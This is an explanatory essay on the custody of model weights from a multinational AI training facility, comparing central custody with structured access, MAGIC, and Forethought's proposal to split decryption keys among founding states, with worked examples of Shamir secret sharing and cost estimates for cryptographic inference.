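# Who holds the model weights from a jointly run AI training facility

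## What a shared training facility makes, and why it can be copied

A joint AI training facility is a computing site that several states would fund and govern together to train advanced AI models. Its advocates want states to share the very large cost, and they want each state to know that the others are not training stronger models in private. Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone who has a copy of that file and suitable chips can run the model elsewhere, without the consent of the states that paid for it. Joint control of the site therefore does not settle who controls the weights, and the proposals differ on who should hold them.

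### Training, weights and inference

A current AI model is a long mathematical formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The weights start out random, so the model's output is noise at first. During training, a program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next token (a word or word fragment), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training, on chosen examples and graded exercises, turn the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions but declines some of them. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, and the code for the formula is fairly short.

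Inference is running the finished model on new input, with the weights fixed. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again to change what the model does, using far less data than the original training and at a small fraction of the cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while someone else might do it to remove the model's refusals.

### Why states might train together

Money is the plainer motive for sharing a facility. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the cost of a frontier training run, one at the largest scale of its day, at $10–100 million, and expected it to reach $10–100 billion within a decade if the trend held. The cluster, the linked chips that perform the run, typically costs about ten times as much as the run. These figures date from September 2024 and the later ones only extend a trend, but the argument holds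 even if they are inexact. Past a certain size, the machine is too expensive for one budget, which is why European governments built particle accelerators together at CERN. Belfield wants the United States and its allies to build the AI equivalent with private companies, but thinks the F-35 fighter programme is a closer model than CERN because frontier AI has military uses. In that programme, a partner's tier reflects how much it pays and determines how much technology it receives and how early it gets access.

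The other motive is fear of a rival's hidden project. A government that suspects a rival of training a stronger model has a reason to hurry and skimp on testing. If every large training run takes place on a site that all the partners govern, each can see what the others are making. This works only if the partners stop training such models elsewhere, and *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research group Forethought, notes that proposals for international projects generally require all frontier development to happen inside them. Forethought's preferred version, set out in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would let members train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetical operations only with the project's approval and under its oversight. Belfield's proposal would have much the same effect through the chip trade. Manufacturers would sell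 their newest chips to the joint project first, and perhaps in time to nobody else.

### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no group of states has built, or publicly agreed to build, a shared facility for training frontier models under a promise to limit such training elsewhere.

The nearest thing is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven EU states and the European Commission launched in Paris on 2 December. The French presidency's announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), promises more than €1 billion for the first phase and gives a planned contribution of 100 million hours a year of public time on GPUs, the chips used to train models. That is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. According to Belfield, Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000. The comparison is rough, because EFAI's chips may well be newer and its industrial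 partners will add computing time. Still, Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* may promise too much in describing EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models, due to start in the second quarter of 2027.

EFAI also has a different aim, which is to catch up with the United States and China. Boursorama's *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets* (2026) reports that at the same summit President Macron spoke of winning a race against the two countries, and Commission President von der Leyen complained that both were restricting access to advanced technology. Mutual restraint has no evident part in this programme. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* points out that the founders profess open science and hope for new companies, yet their communiqué sets no licence for the models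 or their parameters. The governments that have come closest to a joint facility have not said who may hold the models it produces.

Other schemes share a feature or two with a joint training facility. TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026) reports that Canada is joining EuroHPC, Europe's network of public supercomputers, but that network is a pool of machines for many separate users. The Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build a European frontier model, which Dutch IT Channel's *EUROPA-consortium wint AI-miljoenenproject* describes as open-source. If that includes the weights, anyone may download them, and who holds them hardly matters. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible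 international oversight body, which would inspect models built by others. For now, only proposals describe how a joint frontier facility would treat its weights.

### While the model is in training

Partners have the most leverage over one another during the training run, because a large run is hard to hide and easy to interrupt. By Belfield's figures, the data centre that trained Llama 3 drew 27 megawatts. He expected a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which he thought possible by 2030, to need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people uses. To build a second facility of that size, a state would have to buy chips from a handful of suppliers and secure the electricity, and both leave traces. Paying its share of the joint facility would also leave it less money for a secret one.

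Inside the facility, the partners would have to tell one another when a run begins, how long it will last, how much computing it takes and what data it uses. A run takes months, so there is time for an objection to have an effect. Forethought would spread the data centres over the founding states, with half of them in the United States, and fit them with kill switches that every founder's leadership could use. Belfield describes a subtler mechanism that would give each partner a veto, because the chips would start a job only after all the parties had approved it with cryptographic signatures. In 2024 he treated this as a feature that chip designers still had to develop.

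All of this assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that the strongest models will keep needing enormous computing power in one place. Better algorithms, or good methods of training across scattered sites, would let a cheat use a smaller facility. Belfield cites an experiment in which a model of 1.3 billion parameters took roughly twice as long to train when the work was spread across sites. That model was tiny by present standards, so the result is weak evidence about a frontier run, but a state bent on secrecy might accept the doubled training time.

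### What is left when training ends

The end product is small. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each as a number of two bytes:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive from an ordinary electronics shop. The leading companies seldom publish parameter counts, so one trillion is only a round figure, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. A model five times as large would fill five such drives, and engineers can often store weights at one byte each with little loss of quality. The largest Llama 3 model, trained on 16,000 chips, has 405 billion parameters, or about 0.8 terabytes at two bytes each. Guards, network monitors and the time a transfer takes may still be obstacles to copying the weights, but the file is not too large to carry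 away.

Copying model weights is also hard to detect. Belfield compares a joint facility to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations, with inspectors watching for diversion. The comparison is useful for thinking about licences and inspections, but not about theft. Stolen uranium leaves a shortfall in the plant's inventory, whereas copying a weights file leaves the original unchanged. The only sign may be a line in an access log, which the machine's administrator might be able to alter.

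No one can recall a copy of the weights, either. Some companies publish open-weight models, which users can download and run on their own hardware, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains. Those copies keep working even if the publisher later regrets the release. Stolen copies keep working too, and the kill switches in Forethought's design stop only the project's own data centres. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of how the US government might handle an AI crisis, calls for protecting the weights before developers build sufficiently capable systems, since a leak or theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond.

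Whoever copies the weights also needs computing to run the model. As a rule of thumb, training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, and producing one token with the finished model takes about 2*N*. Training therefore takes as much computing as producing 3*D* tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 8.1 × 10¹¹ for each token produced. Producing a billion tokens, enough to fill several thousand books, would take about 1/47,000 of the computing used for training. How much computing makes a copy worth having depends on what the holder wants from it. A government that wants to run millions of copies day and night needs a great deal more, but it can start with a machine far smaller than the training machine its partners were watching.

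A joint facility therefore gives a partner who means to cheat an easier option than building a secret rival cluster, which is slow, expensive and hard to hide. The partner can pay its share, let the joint project finish, and leave with a copy of the weights.

### Ownership, custody, use and alteration

Proposals often speak of "control" or "access" where four different things are at stake.

Legal ownership is the title that a treaty or a court recognises. In the draft treaty that accompanies Forethought's proposal, the international organisation owns the models, and its members may vote to transfer the intellectual property to a private company. Legal title offers more protection against a company subject to a court's jurisdiction than against a sovereign state that already has the weights on its own computers.

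Custody is physical and technical control, which means having the disks, the encryption keys and the administrator's passwords. Custody and ownership can end up with different parties without anyone intending it. Forethought proposes that the organisation hire one or more AI companies to develop the AI in data centres, half of them in the United States. Unless the project took special precautions, a company's engineers would be handling weights that belong to an international body, inside buildings that one member's police could enter.

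The right to run the model does not require either. Under the same draft, countries outside the project that keep to its limits could buy access through an interface, sending queries and getting back answers. This is usually called structured access. The user never sees the weights, and the operator can cut the user off.

Alteration is the right to fine-tune the model. Belfield would let licensed companies or agencies in the partner states adapt it to particular uses, while inspectors watched for fine-tuning that gave it dangerous abilities. A partner can also have this right without custody if it sends its training data to the custodian, which does the fine-tuning, as some AI companies already do for their customers.

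The dispute is mostly about custody, because custody tends to bring use and alteration with it. A treaty can assign ownership, custody, use and alteration to four different parties, but whoever has the weights in readable form, and the chips, can run the model and retrain it whatever the contract says. An owner or user without custody can do only what the custodian allows.

### Four views of custody

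Belfield describes two options for holding the weights. A single custodian could keep them and give the partners structured access, or a licensed holder in every partner state could receive a copy and be inspected on its use. Forethought would encrypt the weights and spread the parts among the founding members so that unlocking the model would take two thirds of them, if engineers can make such a scheme work. Another view is that no custody arrangement can hold between real rivals. Belfield takes this view of a joint project between the United States and China, which he calls "neither feasible nor desirable", chiefly because the risk of espionage and theft would be too high.

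## One custodian keeps the weights and partners get access

Under the simplest custody rule for a joint facility, one custodian keeps the weights in a single guarded place, and the partners, with their companies and universities, use the model through an interface. This rule relies on structured access, an idea Shevlane (2022) set out in *Structured Access* with AI companies and their customers in mind. In his terms, the interface provides the model as a tool, not as information, so users can run it without receiving the weights.

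Sharing only part of the information doesn't work as a compromise. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose offensive outputs worried its makers at Microsoft. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't do anything with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

### Why keep the weights in one place

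The best argument for a single custodian is that the partners can change their minds. If central access proves too restrictive, they can agree to hand out copies later, but they can't take copies back once they have handed them out. Postponing the choice is valuable because when a training run ends, nobody knows everything the new model can do or who will govern each partner state in ten years. Shevlane adds the risk that recipients may pass the software on.

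One site is also easier to guard than ten. Suppose that a well-defended site has a 2% chance of losing its weights to a thief in any year. With ten such sites, the chance that at least one of them loses the weights is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%.

The 2% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the sites are independent and equally secure. In practice, the weakest partner's site would probably be much less secure than average, while a single site would attract every thief's attention. Still, a thief needs only one copy, and each new holder adds another place to steal it from.

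Shevlane answers the usual objection to central custody, that it concentrates power, with a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. Someone who receives a copy gains the freedom to use the technology as they like, but no power over how others use it. If ten states each had a copy, each would have that freedom but no say in what the other nine did. If they kept one copy in common, they could make rules that bind them all. The reply is good as long as the partners govern the custodian together. If one state appoints the staff and writes the rules, the others can't use the technology as they like and have no say in how it is used.

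### What the custodian can do with a query

Suppose an analyst in a partner's health ministry asks the model how an epidemic might spread. The custodian's servers record the account, the time, the request and the answer. If the ministry ran its own copy, only the ministry would have a record. With a central log, the custodian can detect patterns that aren't visible in any single request, such as someone using one account to send many thousands of systematic questions and train a rival model on the answers.

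The same log would be valuable to the custodian's intelligence service, if it has one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which calls for mid-sized powers to build a joint model without depending on the United States or China, warns that states supplying AI could copy the sensitive data that others send to it. Shevlane believes that operators can monitor use in ways that protect privacy. A defence ministry would probably want to test that before entering sensitive data.

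The custodian also decides who may use the model and for what purpose, and it can change these rules overnight. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 sorted uses into those it considered generally safe, those it forbade, and those it would judge case by case. A model can also be trained to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds a copy can retrain it to answer them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a finer method, in which the developer keeps one version of the model without a dangerous skill and another with it, and opens the second only to users who have passed a review. A partner's vaccine laboratory could then get help that the general public could not. The paper also describes access control in AI as an "emerging area", so a joint facility might have to work out much of this for itself.

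If the custodian discovers months after release that the model gives usable help with a weapon, it can replace one file, and every partner's next query will reach the corrected model. Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*, writes that once weights are released, there is no kill switch that works at scale, no update that the developer can enforce, and no central audit trail. She is writing about weights that anyone may download, and a dozen governments holding licensed copies would be much easier to reach than the public. But a government that preferred the old version could quietly keep it. Shevlane mentions software licences that expire unless the owner renews them, but considers them less secure than keeping the model on the owner's servers.

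Finally, the custodian can measure how much computing each partner's queries use, so it can set quotas and show every partner the totals. If each partner held its own copy of the weights, the others would have to estimate its use from its chip purchases and electricity consumption. The totals may matter most to states that joined because they feared falling behind, since a partner secretly increasing its use of the model tenfold is the kind of surprise they wanted to avoid.

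### MAGIC: a sealed site with a world monopoly

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose the most centralised facility, which would have a world monopoly on developing advanced AI. MAGIC's members would ban larger training runs everywhere else, have cloud-computing companies enforce the ban, check one another's enforcement, and deny chips to states that stayed out or cheated.

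The suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations is out of date. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly forty times as many, and Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is a thousand times the suggested one. Yet Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the threshold over time, because better algorithms achieve more with the same computing. A MAGIC founded now would have to start with a much higher limit or forbid the training of models that people already use.

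The site would have no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their private lives monitored, and they could go to prison for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues want neutral ground and suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. To show that secrets can last, they point to the Manhattan Project, whose purpose stayed hidden from 1942 to 1946 even though it employed 130,000 people at its peak. The example supports their case poorly because, as Belfield notes, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and several others were spying on the project for the Soviet Union.

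Members would first receive scientific results, such as a cure for cancer, after MAGIC had checked that they were safe to release. These cost almost nothing to share. General-purpose systems would come later, and member states would fairly divide the gains from any they deployed. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say whether deployment means answering queries or distributing copies. This is a serious gap because the site is isolated, and a machine with no outside connection cannot answer outside queries. To serve its members directly, MAGIC would have to move the weights to a second, connected site or open a guarded channel into the first, and either would make the weights less secure. A footnote suggests a "compute bank" that outsiders could use remotely under monitoring, but it would lend out computing power, and it is unclear whether MAGIC's own models would run there.

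### Belfield's central access

Belfield's first option looks more like how AI companies already sell their models. A US-led group of allies trains a model, and users in all the partner countries get access from the centre through an interface. He lists better information security and a lower risk that someone takes or misuses the weights as advantages. He also concedes that partners may want the weights, partly because a model runs faster and more efficiently close to its users.

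The machines would be in the United States, and the American national security community would run the physical, digital and personnel security. Belfield acknowledges that staff might have to disclose their finances and sexual preferences, ask permission to attend conferences abroad, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. He expects these conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research.

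Belfield considers several ways to share decisions, including consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted by money, but predicts that the partners will get none of them. He expects the US government to decide and the others to be notified or consulted. He also expects the US to have the most access to the model, and allows that it may not want to share any.

### Host state, company or secretariat

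| Proposal | Custodian | Who decides on access | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield, first option | US host, with private partners | Mainly the US government | Partners' shares, grounds for refusal, appeals |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | International body on neutral ground | The body itself, which vets what leaves the site | Voting, queries, who defends the site |
| Abecassis and colleagues | A central body, as one option among several | The founding members | The choice between central service, licences and open release |

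A host state has the police and the counter-intelligence service that a custodian needs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, developers may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. This supports at least a large role for a government. But the host also wants to use the model, and may be competing with the partners whose queries it reads.

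A contracted company would bring experience of serving millions of users. Under Forethought's proposal, such companies would only do development, and governments would control deployment and any release of the weights. Those decisions would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could not make them alone. It could decide most other matters alone, and these could include suspending a partner's account if that counted as ordinary business rather than a deployment decision. The company would also have to obey the government of the country where it worked, which would limit its independence as a custodian.

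An international secretariat has no economy or army of its own to favour. Shevlane imagines a central body that hosts models from many developers and decides on access by common standards, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts regulators in charge of the tiers of access. Either scheme would take decisions about access away from the model's developer. But a secretariat depends on its host state for guards and electricity. The secretariat could decide who gets access while the host protects the building. This division of labour seems the most attractive of the three options for the other partners, as long as the host respects the secretariat's decisions.

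### The F-35 as a precedent

Belfield compares relations among the allies to the F-35 fighter, or Joint Strike Fighter, programme, which offers some evidence on how partners live with one state's control. *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006), by GAO, the office that audits US government programmes for Congress, describes the programme as the Defense Department's largest international effort to develop and produce a major weapon. GAO (2003) estimated that buying about 2,600 aircraft and their support equipment would cost $200 billion. Belfield puts initial research and development alone at $400 billion, which is hard to reconcile with GAO's estimate, so his comparison with the price of a giant AI cluster should be treated with caution.

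The programme had eight foreign partners, and Britain was the only one in the first tier. Partners' companies won contracts to supply parts and services, and Shephard Media reports that British firms got the largest share by value. But there was a quarrel over access to the software's source code, the form of a program that engineers can read and change.

FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum* reports that in March 2006 British and Australian defence officials told Congress they would not join the next phase of the F-35 programme without guaranteed access to the technology for operating and maintaining their aircraft. Later that year President Bush and Prime Minister Blair agreed that Britain would be able to "operate, upgrade, employ and maintain" the F-35 and so retain "operational sovereignty", but the details are secret. *Joint Strike Fighter Systems*,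 a study of the aircraft's software, reports a belief that the United States never transferred the code.

In November 2009 Reuters reported, in a story quoted by Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program*, that the United States would not give the F-35's source code to any partner, even Britain. The British defence ministry replied the next month, in Reuters' *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*, that it had the data it needed at that stage and expected to keep receiving it under the 2006 agreement. Both statements can be true, because Britain could have everything it needed to fly and maintain the aircraft without having what it would need to rewrite the software on its own.

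The partners won some protection against monitoring. Defense News described a tool that lets a partner review and block data that the aircraft's support system would otherwise send abroad. But according to *US Software Stranglehold Threatens F-35 Foreign Operations*, a Defense-Aerospace trade article hostile to the arrangement, the support servers were still American in March 2025, and so was the ownership of the code. The article contrasts this with the Typhoon, a fighter whose mission data Britain rewrites at home.

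So close allies will pay for a system that they cannot alter, and will complain about it for years without leaving. That is encouraging for central custody, but F-35 partners are less exposed than partners with query access would be. They have the aircraft on their own airfields and could presumably keep flying them for some time if American support stopped. A partner with query access has no part of the system on its own soil, and its service could end within the hour.

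### If the custodian cuts a partner off

The main objection to this arrangement is that the custodian can withdraw access. Abecassis and colleagues fear that states supplying AI will degrade the service, hold back the best models or cut off customers. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, see a multinational project as the remedy, since it would guarantee members access to their own models. That guarantee depends on the custodian. If the weights are kept in one member's territory under that member's guard, the others still depend on a foreign government to use a model they paid for.

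Defenders of central access can propose contracts to protect partners against a cut-off. Belfield expects allies to settle terms before they join, and Abecassis and colleagues suggest scaling access to what each member contributes. A treaty could add a notice period, arbitration and refunds. These terms would make a cut-off more expensive and embarrassing, which may be enough among friendly governments. But they would not restore the service, and a government can override a company's promises, as happened to European users of an American model for some weeks in June 2026.

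Another reply is to serve the model from several sites under the same custodian, so that the other sites can keep running if one host cuts off access. Staff at the second site must be free to ignore an order from the first host. Each site also needs a full copy of the weights, which a thief or the local government might take. That added risk may be worth accepting for continuity with two or three sites, but with a site in every partner state, custody would hardly be central.

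Partners could also ask for a guaranteed share of the computing that runs the model. A quota sets the most that a partner may use, whereas a guarantee sets the least that it must get. Suppose the facility reserves 10,000 chips for queries, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. A model with one trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations for each token, so the most the chips could produce is

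10,000 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 5 million tokens a second.

A partner with a 10% share could count on at most 500,000 of these, and on fewer in practice, because chips seldom run at full speed. If the next model is twice as large, the same share yields half as many tokens. If the guarantee were instead measured only in tokens, the custodian could honour it with a smaller and weaker model. The agreement would therefore have to specify the model as well as the computing, and partners would need a way to test which version they were using. Such a guarantee would protect a partner well against slow neglect, but a host that had decided to break the agreement could break the guarantee too.

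The partners can restrain such a host because it needs them. Belfield proposes that they decide every year or two whether to pay for the next cluster, so a state that lost access could refuse its next contribution, much as Britain threatened to do in 2006. Some allies also control parts of the chip supply chain, above all Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands, which makes equipment for producing them. Belfield doubts how far East Asian allies would use this control, because they rely on the United States for their defence. The partners' leverage also depends on the custodian wanting another model. If one model gave its holder a lasting lead, the host would need the partners' next payment much less, just when losing access would hurt them most.

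## The keys to the weights are divided among the partners

Under central custody, a partner that loses access can complain or refuse its next payment, but it cannot lock the custodian out. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would give the partners that power, because two thirds of its nine founding members would have to combine their parts of the key to unlock the encrypted weights. Five of the founders, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Advanced chip manufacturing depends on the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

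Forethought says the encryption is there "to guard against defection by the US". For example, the US might seize the data centres once they have produced AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Forethought proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible" and expects many of the plan's details to be wrong. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author says they have become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all.

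Intelsat, the plan's namesake, shared its technology more freely than the plan would. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) says the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network, and members received free access to its inventions and technical data. A forum discussion of the paper suggests giving the founders of an AI project only "encrypted chunks" of the weights.

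### How to split a key

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. The key is a number, typically 256 bits long. Forethought suggests dividing it with "Shamir's Secret Sharing or a similar method". The cryptographer Adi Shamir published his method in 1979, in *How to Share a Secret*.

The method relies on the fact that *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. If *k* partners are to be needed to recover the key, it is hidden in a random polynomial of that degree, and each partner receives one point on it.

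Suppose the key is 5, there are five partners, and any three should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 13, a prime number, so the possible keys run from 0 to 12. The machine that splits the key picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and forms

q(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x² (mod 13).

The constant term is the key. Partners 1 and 2 receive q(1) = 11 and q(2) = 8. Partner 3 receives q(3) = 9, because 5 + 12 + 18 = 35, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 13. Partners 4 and 5 receive 1 and 10.

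Partners 1, 2 and 3 can now recover the key. For any polynomial of degree two, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3), so they compute

3 × 11 − 3 × 8 + 9 = 18, which leaves 5.

Partners 3, 4 and 5 use different multipliers and get the same answer:

10 × 9 − 15 × 1 + 6 × 10 = 135, which also leaves 5.

If partners 1 and 2 meet without a third, they can work out only that the key is 9 + q(3). If q(3) is 0, the key is 9; if it is 1, the key is 10; and so on through all thirteen possibilities. Every value of q(3) is equally likely because the machine chose its two numbers at random, so the pair know no more about the key than someone with no share, however much computing power they have.

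Forethought's nine founders would need a polynomial of degree five, so that any six points recover the key and five reveal nothing about it. They would also need a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ to encode a 256-bit key.

It is far easier to encrypt the weights file once, store copies wherever they are useful, and split only the key than to split the whole file, because every share is as large as the secret itself. Nine shares of a 32-byte key take up 288 bytes. Nine shares of a 2-terabyte file would take up 18 terabytes, and the founders would have to bring together 12 terabytes of shares for each unlocking. Cutting the file into nine ordinary pieces would be worse than either method, since each founder could read its own ninth of the model and six founders would still be missing a third of it.

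### Six of nine, and 52 per cent

Unlocking the weights would take two thirds of the nine founders, so any six could do it and any four could prevent it. This rule is meant to stop the United States from taking the model alone, but any six of the other eight founders, all US allies, would also have enough shares to unlock the weights without it. Forethought doesn't spell out this implication, but 28 of the 84 possible groups of six founders exclude the United States.

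The voting rules favour the United States instead. Votes follow equity, and releasing the weights is a major decision that needs two thirds of the vote, so the United States could block it with its 52%. Forethought's summary also requires two thirds of the founders to agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition. Under the treaty text alone, the United States could win the vote with enough support from countries outside the founding group, which may buy equity from a reserved 23%, but still be unable to unlock the weights if it could not get five more founders to produce their key shares. Six allies could unlock the file even if they had lost the vote or never held one.

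One fix, proposed in *How to Share a Secret*, is to give senior people several shares of the key, such as three for a company's president and one for an ordinary executive. Suppose the United States held four shares, the other eight founders held one each, and unlocking the weights took nine of the twelve. The eight allies together would be one share short, and the United States would need five of them.

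| Rule | Can the US unlock alone? | Can the allies unlock without the US? | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine, one share each | No | Yes, any six of them | Any four founders |
| Eight of nine, one share each | No | Yes, if all eight agree | Any two founders |
| Nine of nine, one share each | No | No | Any founder |
| Nine of twelve, with four for the US | No | No | The US, or any four allies |

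The nine-of-twelve rule is also the closest to the original Intelsat arrangement. According to Forethought, the United States began with 60.1% of Intelsat's votes and could not fall below 50.5%, but important decisions needed a further 12.5%, which could not be reached without European members. The United States would probably insist on something similar. Its allies could then stop it from seizing the weights, but it could still lock everyone out by refusing to use its keys.

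### Lost shares, colluding partners and departures

If recovering the key takes six of nine shares, the founders can lose three to fire, war or incompetence. If they lose a fourth, none of them can decrypt the file, and they must train the model again unless someone has kept another copy. Lowering the threshold would make this less likely, but fewer partners would then need to conspire to recover the key without the others.

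A thief has to break into six vaults instead of one. If each of the nine founders runs the invented 2% yearly risk used earlier for a single site, the chance that six or more lose their key shares in one year is about

84 × 0.02⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹,

or one in 200 million. The real risk would be much higher, because the founders might all buy the same storage device and a spy service that defeated one could defeat the rest. Still, it shows how much a threshold can help against ordinary theft.

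Dividing the keys offers less protection against governments that collude. A share is a number, so six founders could pool copies of theirs without the other three noticing. The Five Eyes members, whose agencies have cooperated for decades, would hold five of the six shares needed.

A founder could also sabotage an unlocking by submitting a false share. This would produce the wrong key, and in the basic method nobody could tell who had lied. Cryptographers have since devised versions in which members can check one another's shares.

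It is also hard to revoke a departing partner's piece of the key. *How to Share a Secret* counts a leaver's piece as deleted only when the leaver has made it inaccessible even to himself, and a government that leaves in anger has no reason to do that. The remaining founders can instead draw a new random polynomial with the same key as its constant term and issue themselves new points. The leaver's old point does not work with the new ones. But the old points still work with each other, so at least four of the nine original founders must actually destroy theirs, and no one can prove that they have destroyed a number. It would be safer to encrypt the weights again under a new key and erase every file that the old key opens, but if somebody has kept a copy, the old key will still open it.

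If one of the nine founders left, unlocking the weights would still require six of the remaining eight, because two thirds of eight rounds up to six. Three refusals could then block it, instead of four.

### A running model has to be unlocked

Suppose six founders consent and the model goes into service. A chip cannot do useful arithmetic on conventionally encrypted weights, so each server decrypts them into its memory. Someone who controls that server can then copy the weights without any of the key shares. Even if the founders refuse the next unlocking, the copy will still work.

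Key-splitting is weakest in the case for which Forethought proposes it. Forethought worries that the United States will seize the data centres after AGI exists, and by then the model would presumably be running, with half the machines on American soil. A popular model runs day and night on thousands of chips, so its weights would be readable somewhere almost all the time. They would also be readable for months during training.

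Splitting the keys remains useful for backups, for weights in transit between sites, and for models the project has withdrawn. It may be most useful for a model that the partners have trained, tested and judged too dangerous to run, since nobody routinely needs to unlock it.

Sealed hardware, such as chips with confidential computing or a secure weight module, could decrypt the weights where even the server's operator cannot read them. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which such chips run less than 7% slower with this protection. The partners would then depend on the seal to protect the weights on machines in the host's possession. The alternative is to never put the whole model in one machine.

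### Computing on weights that stay in pieces

Multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from numbers that none of them can see whole. If a weight is 7, for example, one founder might hold a random-looking piece, 3, and another the rest, 4. To multiply the weight by an input of 2 without either founder seeing the 7, they compute 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8 separately, then add the results to get 14.

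This gets harder after the model's first layer, because the input is then in pieces too. The product is

(a₁ + a₂)(b₁ + b₂) = a₁b₁ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂,

and neither founder can compute the two middle terms alone. They have to exchange disguised values and use up random numbers prepared in advance. Steps that involve comparisons or exponentials, which an ordinary chip handles easily, take many such exchanges. A language model performs these steps in every layer for every token.

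*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks under this or related kinds of cryptographic protection. The largest model that any system ran under full protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023 and 13 billion in 2024. It has not grown since, while ordinary models have passed a trillion parameters. One system reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation.

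Das and colleagues also fitted curves to the published costs of systems including SIGMA, PUMA and BumbleBee, and extended the curves to larger models.

| Time to produce one token | Published, 7–13 billion parameters | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two parties and a trusted helper) | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds |
| PUMA (three parties) | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
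| BumbleBee (two parties) | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An unprotected model of 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. A 405-billion-parameter model would take about 43 hours to produce a 400-token answer (about 300 words) at SIGMA's projected speed, and about 43 days at PUMA's. SIGMA's times exclude preparation, which for the largest model means delivering about 4.9 terabytes of single-use key material.

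The figures for large models are extrapolations, and Das and colleagues warn against using them to rank systems. Of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems, they found only one with directly comparable results. But the gap to ordinary inference is a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, so the method would be useless for serving a frontier model even if the projections were several times too high.

Recent improvements are smaller. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) cuts SIGMA's running time by 19–33%. The new system processes a 128-token text with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in about 1.1 seconds, while the two servers exchange 0.8 gigabytes of data and use up 12 gigabytes of keys.

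A joint facility would probably face more overhead than these tests suggest. Ma and colleagues aim to hide the user's question and by default treat the weights as public, whereas a joint facility would need to keep the weights secret. They also assume that the two servers follow the protocol and don't collude. States that distrust one another would want protection against a party that breaks the protocol, which adds considerably more overhead, and they would want more than two or three parties. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five raised the delay from under a second to several seconds, on small networks and excluding the time messages take to travel. *From Models to Services* (2026) ranks cryptographic inference as the strongest protection it covers, but notes that most evaluations stop at models about the size of BERT, which has a few hundred million parameters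 at most.

### Giving each partner some of the layers

An approach that needs much less computation is to give each partner an unencrypted block of the model's layers. Each partner runs its block and passes the intermediate numbers to the next, as machines in large data centres already do. No partner has the whole model, but a dishonest partner might collect the other blocks one at a time over a long period.

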